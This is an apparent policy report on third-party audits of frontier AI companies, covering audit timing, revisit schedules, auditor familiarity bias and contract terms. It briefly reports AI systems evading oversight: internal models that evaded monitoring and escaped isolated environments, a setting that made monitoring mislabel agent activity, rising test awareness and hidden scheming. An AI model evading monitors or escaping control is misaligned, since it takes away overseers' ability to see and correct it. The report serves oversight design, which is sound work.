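| Stage | Work | Days in a 20-day plan | Days in a 5-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Open accounts, connect the test software, read the developer's documents | 2 | 1 |
| First runs | Run existing tests unchanged | 3 | 1.5 |
| Repairs | Find broken tools, wrong settings and refusals, then repeat the affected tests | 3 | 0.5 |
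| Elicitation | Improve prompts and tools, build new tests to follow up odd results | 6 | 0.5 |
| Analysis | Read transcripts, look for cheating, estimate uncertainty | 3 | 0.5 |
| Writing | Draft the conclusion and its limits | 2 | 0.5 |
| Developer's comments | Correct errors, settle what is confidential | 1 | 0.5 |

Shortening the audit window from 20 days to five cuts the time for elicitation from six days to half a day, because the other stages can't shrink as much. If each day of elicitation has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a particular hidden ability, the chance of finding it falls from 74 per cent to 11 per cent.

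Cutting the repairs is also dangerous. If a tool crashes in every run of a task, the model scores zero whether or not it can do the task. The code therefore includes engineering support to fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". In a five-day audit, the team may discover such a bug on the fourth day and have no time to repeat the test.

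Twelve people working for half a day would put in as many hours of elicitation as one person for six days, but they would probably find less. Someone who sees how an attempt failed can improve the next one, and twelve people working at the same time can't learn from each other's failures as easily. Extra staff are more useful for work that is easy to divide, such as reading transcripts.

Before the window opens, auditors can connect their software to the developer's previous model, rehearse the tests on it and draft the description of their methods. If this frees a day and a half for elicitation, the chance of finding the hidden ability rises from 11 to 36 per cent. But auditors cannot prepare for behaviour that the previous model never showed.

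Apollo Research ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

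Readers should not count Apollo's involvement as evidence that the model is safe or unsafe. Apollo could have published whatever results it had, but readers might have mistaken a lack of findings for evidence of safety. An audit plan should include "no conclusion" as a possible verdict and a commitment to publish it.

### The wrong version or a late finding

Auditors who get access late may have to test whichever version is ready. For instance, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further training can change what a model refuses, how it behaves and what it can do, so results from an early version may not apply to the released one. If the testing window is short, auditors have no time to repeat the tests on the final version.

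Starting earlier does not solve this problem by itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. Auditors therefore have to choose between testing an unfinished model thoroughly and testing the finished one in a hurry.

Auditors can do most of the work, including elicitation, on an early checkpoint, then take two or three days at the end to repeat a fixed set of tests on the launch candidate. The repeated set has to be large enough to reveal a change. Suppose the early version refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and the final one 85 per cent. A standard significance test will detect the drop less than four times in ten if auditors try 50 requests on each version, and about nine times in ten if they try 200 on each.

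If the results differ, the auditors should report both and say that their deeper tests apply only to the early version. Even if the results match, the final training may have introduced a flaw that the repeated tests do not cover.

Developers can help with these checks. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them on the snapshots and the final version. Readers still have to trust the developer's account of the final version, however. A developer can largely avoid that problem if it can freeze the model before the last round of safety tests and release that same version, as xAI told the institute it did with Grok-4.

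Late findings are also harder to act on. If a fix takes 15 working days and auditors report the flaw 20 working days before the release, the developer can still release on schedule. If they report it three working days before, the fix delays the release by 12 working days. By then the developer may have announced a date, promised customers access and reserved computers to run the model.

Managers who face an expensive delay have a reason to demand stronger evidence of a problem, just when the auditors have the least time to collect it. Managers may also choose a quick fix, such as a filter, over retraining the model. A filter may be enough to stop misuse by the public, but it does not remove the harmful ability from the model.

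Auditors can reduce this problem by reporting each serious finding as soon as they have confirmed it. They should also test the most serious risks first, even if other tests, such as routine benchmarks, are easier to set up, because they are then less likely to discover the worst flaw at the end of the audit.

### Why developers keep the window short

According to Charnock and colleagues, long audits need more oversight from the company and may delay releases. Even a few weeks' delay could matter commercially, because a model that performs much better than its competitors may not keep that lead for long.

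The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view of how to use outside assessors. Some of its points support short audit windows, though it does not defend them directly. Repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and it may require a nearly identical version of the model. The forum thinks checking a few of the developer's results may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of ability.

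These are good reasons not to spend four weeks on every model, but they are much weaker for a new flagship model. A developer can lengthen the audit without delaying the release by giving auditors a checkpoint sooner. If Google DeepMind's and xAI's survey answers are accurate, at least two companies have already given an outside evaluator more than three weeks.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a liaison employee could reduce the burden on the developer's staff. But the staff still have to answer questions and fix access problems, and the people who know the model best may be busiest before a release.

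Besides being convenient for developers, short audit windows let evaluators cover more models. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can audit about 12 a year, while a team that spends five can audit nearly 50. With so few qualified evaluators, spending four weeks on every minor update would leave some important models with no outside check.

UK AISI plans to follow quick automated tests with longer, more manual ones when the results are surprising or worrying. A developer could divide audit time in a similar way, reserving a 20-day window for each major model and letting the auditors release the unused days if the early tests showed little change. This works only if the quick tests are sensitive enough. UK AISI considers it an open question how well they predict the results of deeper tests, and an ability that needs skilled elicitation could easily be missing from both the quick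 tests and the list of reasons to extend the audit.

The developer's own estimate of a model's risk shouldn't be the only reason for a short audit. The auditors could take a few days to check the estimate and have the right to continue the audit if they disagree with it.

### When an audit can start

An audit can start before the model is nearly finished. An early start gives the developer more ways to respond to the findings, but auditors get a less accurate view of the product than they would later.

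| Starting point | What auditors can examine | What the developer can still change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Checkpoints, training plans, designs for the developer's own tests | Training data and methods, tests, plans for safeguards | The model will change |
| Before broad internal use | The model before most employees rely on it, with the internal permissions and monitoring planned for it | Who may use it, what its agents may do, how closely staff watch them | Public safeguards may not exist yet |
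| Before public release | The launch candidate and its safeguards | Filters, the choice of customers, the release date, some behaviour if time allows | The company may already have used the model for weeks |
| After release | The product that customers get and evidence from real use | Filters, access, plans for the next model | Harm may already have happened |

UK AISI suggests testing a model during training when its scores on general benchmarks pass the previous state of the art. The European code also calls for tests during development, at "trigger points" that developers must choose, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development. But these lighter tests do not have to follow Appendix 3, so the developer can automate them and involve no outsiders.

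Auditors can do some work before a model exists. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a developer's methods are most valuable early, when the developer can still refine its tests. Fixing a biology test that measures the wrong thing might take a few days at that stage, but in the week before release it means repeating the experiment. An outside reviewer needs only the test plan, so an early review doesn't risk leaking an unreleased model.

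Just before release, auditors can test the model and its safeguards together. This timing suits claims about what customers will be able to do, since the safeguards may not have existed during training. The developer can still tighten a filter or give fewer customers access, but has little time to correct a problem that comes from training.

After release, anyone can test the product, but without special access they have to test it with its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits can prevent evaluators from making enough attempts for a reliable result. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

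Auditors can answer some questions only after release. UK AISI gives the examples of a developer connecting new tools to a model, or outsiders finding new ways to draw out its abilities or get past its safeguards. An audit before release cannot test a method that nobody has invented yet, which is one reason for auditors to return later.

The best time to start an audit depends on the claim it examines. For a claim about dangerous abilities, auditors should do most of their work before broad internal use and repeat a smaller set of tests on the launch candidate. For a claim about public safeguards, they can start later but need the complete product. Reviewing the developer's test plans during training takes few enough resources to include in most audits.

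### Models in use only inside the company

A test tied to public release comes too late for risks that arise from a developer's own use of a model. Developers often give their staff a model before customers get it, and may run it as an agent with access to code and computers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 ended after broad internal deployment, so any danger from internal use began before the auditors finished. xAI said its outside tests ended before broad internal deployment, and the Chinese developer Z.ai said the same of outside tests for hacking skills and scheming, so finishing tests by then seems feasible.

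An audit that starts only when a company prepares to launch a product will miss models that are never publicly released, even if they are more capable than anything on sale. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues report that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical work and to automate parts of their research. They also describe incidents in which internal models evaded monitoring, escaped their isolated environments and reached the open internet.

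To judge whether a company could stop such a breakout, auditors have to examine its permissions, its monitoring and how its staff respond to warnings, as well as the model.

Incidents are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Auditors who start before internal use can arrange for the company to keep records and a copy of the model.

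The European code only partly covers this problem. Developers must complete the full risk assessment, including any outside evaluation, before they place a model on the market, and again under certain later conditions. They may choose wider user access or new tools as trigger points during development, but these lead only to the lighter tests unless the results justify a full assessment.

A developer could reasonably object that it creates many internal versions and cannot wait four weeks before anyone uses each one, because staff have to run a model to learn what it does. An agreement could therefore exempt small experiments and require an audit before a larger step, such as giving most employees access or letting the model's agents change important systems without human approval. During the audit, a small group of researchers could keep using the model in an isolated environment.

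Auditors would still depend on the developer to tell them when it was about to take such a step. A company could give one team access, then another, and describe each extension as an experiment. A limit on the number of users, set in advance and checked by auditors against the access records, would make this harder to hide. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors have a continuous presence inside the company, so they don't have to wait for the developer to announce a change.

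## How often auditors return and how long they stay

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically if any of them fails. For example, a finding that a company's monitors catch most misbehaviour by its internal agents might hold only while the agents keep the same permissions. If the company then gives its agents more access, the finding lapses, and nobody knows how well the monitors work until auditors examine them again.

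### Length of stay

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues compare fixed-length stays, stays that last until the work is done, and a continuous presence.

A fixed stay, such as METR's three weeks at Anthropic, ends on an agreed date even if the auditors still have questions. Both sides can plan around the dates, which may make a developer more willing to take part. But auditors have to estimate, before they understand the systems, how much time they will need. METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI was planned for two days but lasted six. A deadline can also discourage auditors from following up an unexpected finding, since that leaves less time for the tests they promised to complete.

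A flexible stay ends when the auditors meet criteria agreed in advance, such as finishing a list of tests or answering each question with a set level of confidence. This gives them time to repair a broken test and run it again. But the cost is harder to predict, the work may continue after it stops producing much, and the two sides may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues suggest setting a maximum length or requiring both sides to agree to an extension. A developer is least likely to agree when the auditors are finding problems, so a contract could instead let auditors extend their stay once, by a fixed number of days, without the developer's permission.

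The paper favors a continuous presence, mainly because AI companies change quickly. Auditors who stay can examine a change when it happens, test whether a fix still works months later, and start investigating an incident without first negotiating access. They also set up accounts and learn the company's systems only once. Anthropic's chief executive has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors.

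However, a standing team ties up scarce auditors and the staff who support them, and its members may grow too close to the people they review. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic visits could provide comparable assurance where systems change slowly, but they expect such cases to be uncommon.

How infrequent audits can be depends on the claim being checked. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that findings about models go out of date fastest, those about monitoring and access controls more slowly, and those about oversight and decision-making most slowly. A company doesn't need a permanent outside team to check who sits on its safety committee, but the case for one is much stronger when checking the permissions and monitoring of internal agents, which can change from one day to the next.

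If there are too few auditors for a standing team, Charnock and colleagues recommend flexible stays at regular intervals, with extra visits after major changes. They regard this as a temporary substitute that provides far less scrutiny than a standing team.

### Deciding when to return

Auditors who leave need a reason to come back. Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to time their visits.

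| Timing | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, whenever both sides agree | Easy to arrange; suits a first trial | Long gaps; the developer may invite auditors only when it expects good results |
| Periodic, on a fixed schedule | Regular scrutiny; results are comparable over time | May miss the moment of greatest risk; the developer can prepare |
| Event-triggered | Sends scarce auditors where the risk has changed | Depends on the developer to report the event; may come after the harm |
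| Unannounced | Auditors see ordinary working conditions | Hard to arrange security and staff at short notice |

METR's first visit to Anthropic was ad hoc, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. Ad hoc visits are a good way to try out a method, but a reader of one favourable report can't tell whether the developer would have allowed the same visit at a less favourable time.

The main choice for periodic visits is how far apart to schedule them. Gomez and colleagues, who write about companies' own internal auditors, report that other industries usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. They also cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual visits. But quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, because one audit can take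 several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting, and takes staff away from other safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident.

Event triggers, changes or incidents that start a new review, can reduce the need for frequent visits. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large jump in ability, new tools for agents, changes to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. The wording matters because many of these events are visible only inside the company. "Any change that stops monitors from reading more than 5 per cent of agent activity" is easier to check against the company's records than "a material change to monitoring", which leaves the developer to decide what is material.

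Gomez and colleagues describe rapid internal reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, about half the estimated time between major models.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with event-triggered reviews of new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of anything that changes constantly, such as how a model responds through its API. Automated checks are easy to repeat every day, but they detect only the kinds of change their designers thought to measure.

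### How long a flaw goes unnoticed

Suppose auditors visit every *T* days and have a chance *d* of finding a particular flaw on each visit. If the flaw appears at a random time between visits, the next visit is *T*/2 days away on average. The auditors need 1/*d* visits on average to find the flaw, which means 1/*d* − 1 more after the first, each *T* days apart. The mean time to discovery is therefore

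*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

If auditors visit every 90 days and have a 0.5 chance of finding the flaw each time, the mean delay before they find it is 90 × 1.5 = 135 days.

| Time between visits | Mean delay if *d* = 0.2 | Mean delay if *d* = 0.5 | Mean delay if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1,643 days | 548 days | 223 days |
| 90 days | 405 days | 135 days | 55 days |
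| 30 days | 135 days | 45 days | 18 days |
| 7 days | 32 days | 11 days | 4 days |

The table favours frequent visits partly because it keeps *d* the same however short the visits are. Suppose a quarterly visit lasts 15 days, has a 0.5 chance of finding the flaw, and each day is equally productive. If the auditors replace it with three monthly visits of five days, each has only a 0.21 chance, and the mean delay falls from 135 days to 130. If the first day of every visit goes on set-up, and the long visit still has a 0.5 chance, the mean delay with monthly visits is about 152 days, longer than with quarterly visits.

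Continuous assessment would shorten the delay for hard-to-find flaws mainly because auditors would do more work and spend less of their time on set-up. Closing the gaps between visits matters more for flaws that are easy to find. If a 15-day visit has a 0.9 chance of finding the flaw, splitting it into three shorter visits cuts the mean delay from 55 days to 41, ignoring set-up.

Like the formula for extra reviewers, this one is too optimistic when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and on each visit auditors have a 0.9 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one. The average chance is still 0.5, but with quarterly visits the mean delay rises from 135 days to 455, because the hard flaws take an average of 855 days to find.

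### Short lapses and surprise visits

Some problems don't last until the next visit. An engineer might turn off a monitor during a repair and forget to turn it back on for ten days. Suppose auditors make unannounced visits, with a 1 in 90 chance of a visit on any given day. The chance that at least one visit falls within the ten-day lapse is

1 − (89/90)^10 ≈ 0.11.

So they would catch the lapse only 11 per cent of the time, even if every visit during it revealed the problem. To catch half of such lapses, they would have to visit about once every 15 days.

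Visits on fixed dates 90 days apart would also catch an accidental ten-day lapse about 11 per cent of the time, so making the dates unpredictable does not catch more mistakes that happen at random. It helps when a developer could put things in order before a visit and relax afterwards.

Factory audits show why this matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom couldn't escape because emergency exits were locked. The auditors may have missed the locks, but a manager who knew when auditors were coming could also unlock the exits for an afternoon.

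When Short and colleagues compared audits of the same suppliers, auditors found an average of only 0.2 more violations on unannounced visits than on visits with several weeks' notice. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is weak support for surprise visits, but it does not rule out a benefit.

According to Charnock and colleagues, unannounced inspections are standard practice in nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene. They would be harder to arrange at an AI company, which may have to vet the auditors, supply laptops, find staff to supervise them and perhaps pause a large training run. Auditors who already work in the building avoid most of these difficulties, since they can choose a system at random in the morning and test it that afternoon.

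Good records may be more useful than surprise visits for detecting short lapses. If the company keeps logs that staff can't alter, auditors on a quarterly visit can discover that a monitor was off for ten days the month before.

### What auditors gain by returning

Auditors who return can check whether the company has fixed the flaws they found. If it tries to fix five flaws and each fix has an 80 per cent chance of working, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five work. A fix may also cover only the exact case in the auditors' report. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel the activity of internal agents, so monitoring missed it. The company could lock that setting, but an auditor would still want to look for other ways to cause mislabelling.

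Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Returning auditors already have some of that knowledge. If they saw an odd result on their previous visit, they can also bring a test to investigate it, which they might not have had time to build then.

Auditors can learn things by repeating a test that a single test would not show. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They also warn that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, may increase during training and then stop being visible. An auditor who tested only the final version might therefore miss it.

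### How repeated tests lose their value

A test leaks when its questions, or close copies of them, reach the people or data that shape the model. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. The developer might keep the auditors' prompts in its logs and later train on them, or its staff might fix the particular examples they saw in a report. Charnock and colleagues mention that outside checks during training could begin with tests that auditors supply and developers run. This would take few resources, but it gives the developer the questions.

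Leaked test questions can make a model appear safer than before. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of dangerous requests. If 30 of an auditor's 100 test requests leak and the model learns to refuse all 30, it will refuse about 86 of the 100. The auditor would report progress even though the model was no safer on other requests.

A test can also become less reliable with reuse even if its questions stay secret, because the scores alone reveal something about it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests, though not the same ones. Auditors try every version on the same 200 requests, and the developer keeps the one with the best score. That version will typically score about 94 per cent by luck but still block only 90 per cent of new requests. With 2,000 test requests, the best score would be about 91 per cent.

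Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, which means choosing what to try next based on earlier results from the same data. Ordinary margins of error are then too narrow, because they assume the choice came before the results. A developer who uses each score to improve the next version can fit the test much faster than one who picks the best of 20 unrelated versions. Auditors who work permanently in the developer's building are especially likely to cause this problem, because engineers can ask them every week whether the latest version passes.

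Auditors can slow the process by revealing less, for example by giving engineers a pass or a fail instead of an exact score. They can also limit how often anyone may use a set of questions, and keep a separate set for the result they publish. If a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned from the old ones.

New questions make it harder to compare a model with its predecessors. If the developer keeps the earlier version available, auditors can run the new questions on both versions.

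### Inspectors who know the site too well

Auditors who return often may start to trust the staff they review, or look only where they found problems before. The field studies of this effect come from other industries.

Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions that one firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Teams that included someone who had audited the supplier before reported 4 per cent fewer violations, about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5. The study compared audits of the same supplier and controlled for how many it had already had. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably was not sending familiar auditors to the suppliers that had improved most.

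On average, auditors also found 0.9 fewer violations in a supplier's second audit than in its first, 1.3 fewer in its third than in its second, and 0.6 fewer in its fourth than in its third. The factories may have improved, or they may have learned what to hide. If AI auditors find fewer flaws on each visit, they will have the same difficulty telling which explanation is right.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls, a measure that inspectors have less influence over. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006. The rate of recalls was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57 per cent higher after the third, than after the first. Inspection results also predicted future recalls less reliably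 as the investigator gained experience of the plant.

Siemsen told Cutting Tool Engineering, in *UI study*, that a plant might relax its standards when its managers and a returning investigator know each other. Alternatively, the agency may have sent the same investigators back to riskier plants. Ball and colleagues found that plants with products in the strictest approval category saw familiar investigators more often, although a bad result at the previous inspection made no clear difference. They allowed for both factors in their analysis but could not assign investigators at random. The estimate for third visits is also less certain, because there were only 171 of them.

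The study's most useful result for planning an audit, reported in its appendix, is that the higher recall rate appeared when the same investigator inspected a plant several times in a row. When an investigator returned after a colleague had done the previous inspection, the recall rate was lower, by roughly 40 per cent in one version of the analysis. Only 423 of the 1,570 return visits were of this kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that knowing a site is not harmful in itself, and that a break between visits may weaken the relationship with the plant while preserving knowledge of it.

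DOTmed (2017) reported an estimate that rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent. The estimate was projected from the data rather than measured in a trial.

The order and timing of inspections can also affect their results. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Ibanez and Toffel, analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 food inspectors at 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018). Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. They cited fewer as they spent more of the day inspecting and when a visit was likely to make them finish late. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), put the effect of a late finish at about 5 per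 cent.

Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if the effect of the previous visit doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. But nobody knew the true number of violations, so some of the extra citations after a bad visit could have been false alarms.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI audits. Factory and food inspectors mostly check for known kinds of violation, while AI auditors may spend weeks looking for flaws that nobody has listed. Knowing the developer's systems probably helps more in such a search. Missing 4 per cent of findings because of familiarity would be a small loss if that knowledge let auditors discover a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring. But there are only a few frontier developers, so one team that has become too trusting could mislead readers about a large part of the industry.

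The studies justify precautions more than keeping auditors away. An audit leader can alternate the people who examine a system and schedule the hardest checks well before the last afternoon of a fixed stay. If an auditor has just audited a much worse developer, a colleague who has not can score the same evidence separately.

### Resident inspectors and rotation

Some industries already have inspectors on site all the time. Charnock and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps a continuous presence at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. American meat companies may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

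These examples show that companies with dangerous equipment or confidential records can work with outsiders in the building. They do not show how many problems resident inspectors find that periodic visits would have missed. The inspectors work for regulators, whereas an AI company that hosts auditors voluntarily can ask them to leave.

A permanent presence can also change what auditors see. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the auditors can't read. Auditors can compare what people tell them with logs and test results, but they may never learn about a concern an engineer decided not to write down.

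Nuclear power and banking have rules to limit the influence of long relationships. Nuclear inspectors have to rotate between plants, which limits how well they get to know the staff of any one plant. Certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, which makes them less likely to go easy on a possible future employer.

When a plant has at least two residents, the regulator can replace one while the other stays and passes on what they have learned. An AI audit team of six could likewise replace one member every two months, so that each person stayed for a year and five of the six were always familiar with the company. Former members could return after a year away, the pattern that seemed to work best at the medical-device plants.

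Rotation is harder for AI auditors than for nuclear inspectors, because someone who moves directly from one developer to its rival could carry valuable secrets. Spending a year at the auditors' own office between developers would reduce that risk but require more people. Alternating two groups of six at a single developer would take about a third of METR's 35 or so employees.

If an organisation can't spare that many, Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the residents' findings. This takes much less staff time, but reviewers who only read the findings can't notice what the residents have stopped looking for. They would have a better chance if they sometimes chose a system themselves and tested it before reading the residents' notes.

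## Agreeing terms with a developer that controls access

Developers host most outside audits voluntarily, so an auditor's rights come mainly from a contract. Auditors can stay for months, rotate their staff or make surprise visits only if the developer lets them. A weak clause can make a report misleading even when every sentence in it is accurate. For example, if the contract lets management choose who is interviewed, auditors may truthfully report that nobody they spoke to knew of a problem.

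### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October 2026. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, on 16 November. Anthropic's terms in the table come from CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger thezvi quotes long passages from OpenAI and Apollo Research.

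| Agreement | Team and length | Scope | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; no end date given | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | No prior approval; Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |
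| OpenAI and METR | Not stated | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring still under negotiation | Not stated | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people; four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others who approach it | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
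| OpenAI and Transluce | Team size not stated; six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | OpenAI may request removal of any non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish lessons; OpenAI may redact confidential information |

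Some of these terms may soon change. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, that would last about eight weeks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR do a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring. Neither plan was final in November.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to upset the developer, even if nobody asks for a softer report. Being paid by the developer adds to that pressure. Like METR, Transluce takes no fee for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Refusing a fee removes only some of the pressure, because an unpaid auditor still needs the developer's permission to return.

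A developer can also influence an audit by choosing the individuals who do it. OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who works on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds, but a developer could use the same power to keep out its best-informed critic. The contract could say: "The developer may reject a reviewer only for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest reasons, which it must give in writing within five working days. The auditor may publish the number of rejections."

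Other business between an auditor and a developer can matter more than the audit fee. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should carry less weight as an independent check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules should cover investments, acquisition talks and job offers, and continue to apply for some time after the audit ends.

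### An experiment on who pays

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants.

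They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new system, which changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

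Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might achieve little unless someone repeated the measurements, and random assignment might not help much if auditors still relied on the plant for their fee.

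A central pool of funding would be the easiest part to copy in AI. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and an independent body could use it to pay auditors at a fixed rate. Random assignment is harder, because only one or two organisations may have the expertise to audit a particular claim. When several teams are qualified, the body could exclude those with conflicts of interest and choose one of the rest at random.

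Repeat checks may be the most useful part to copy. A second team could rerun ten of an audit's 50 tests, chosen at random after the first team had submitted its results. If five of the 50 results were false, the second team would have a 69 per cent chance of rerunning at least one of the tests that produced them. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model, with the same settings and tools, until the checks were complete.

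Rerunning tests would expose invented or careless results, but not a dangerous ability that neither team thought to look for. The Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants against legal limits, and the regulator could punish plants that broke them. Many AI audits have no agreed limit and no regulator to act on their findings. Repeating the experiment with AI audits might therefore make auditors more honest but do little to make developers safer.

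### Scope and requests for more access

A narrow scope can keep auditors away from the most serious problems. METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

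A contract can limit the damage from the developer's control over access by letting the auditors publish the scope they asked for alongside the scope they got. It can also let them spend perhaps a fifth of their time on anything that worries them. If the auditors are examining one training run and see that its agents used passwords from another system, they should be able to investigate.

The scope should also set a cutoff date for the system being assessed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's agent monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the auditors had not verified the fixes.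 A clause giving them two days to retest would have let them report on the fixes too.

Auditors can't know at the start everything they will need, so they also need a way to request more access. Transluce can do this during its pilot, though OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This will show readers the gaps in access but won't close them. According to Mother Jones, Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Because OpenAI's main assets are its models and code, a broad reading of "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything an auditor wants.

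Charnock and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which auditors get whatever they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would give auditors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. This is much easier to apply than a promise of "appropriate" access, because auditors can compare their permissions with those of a named job.

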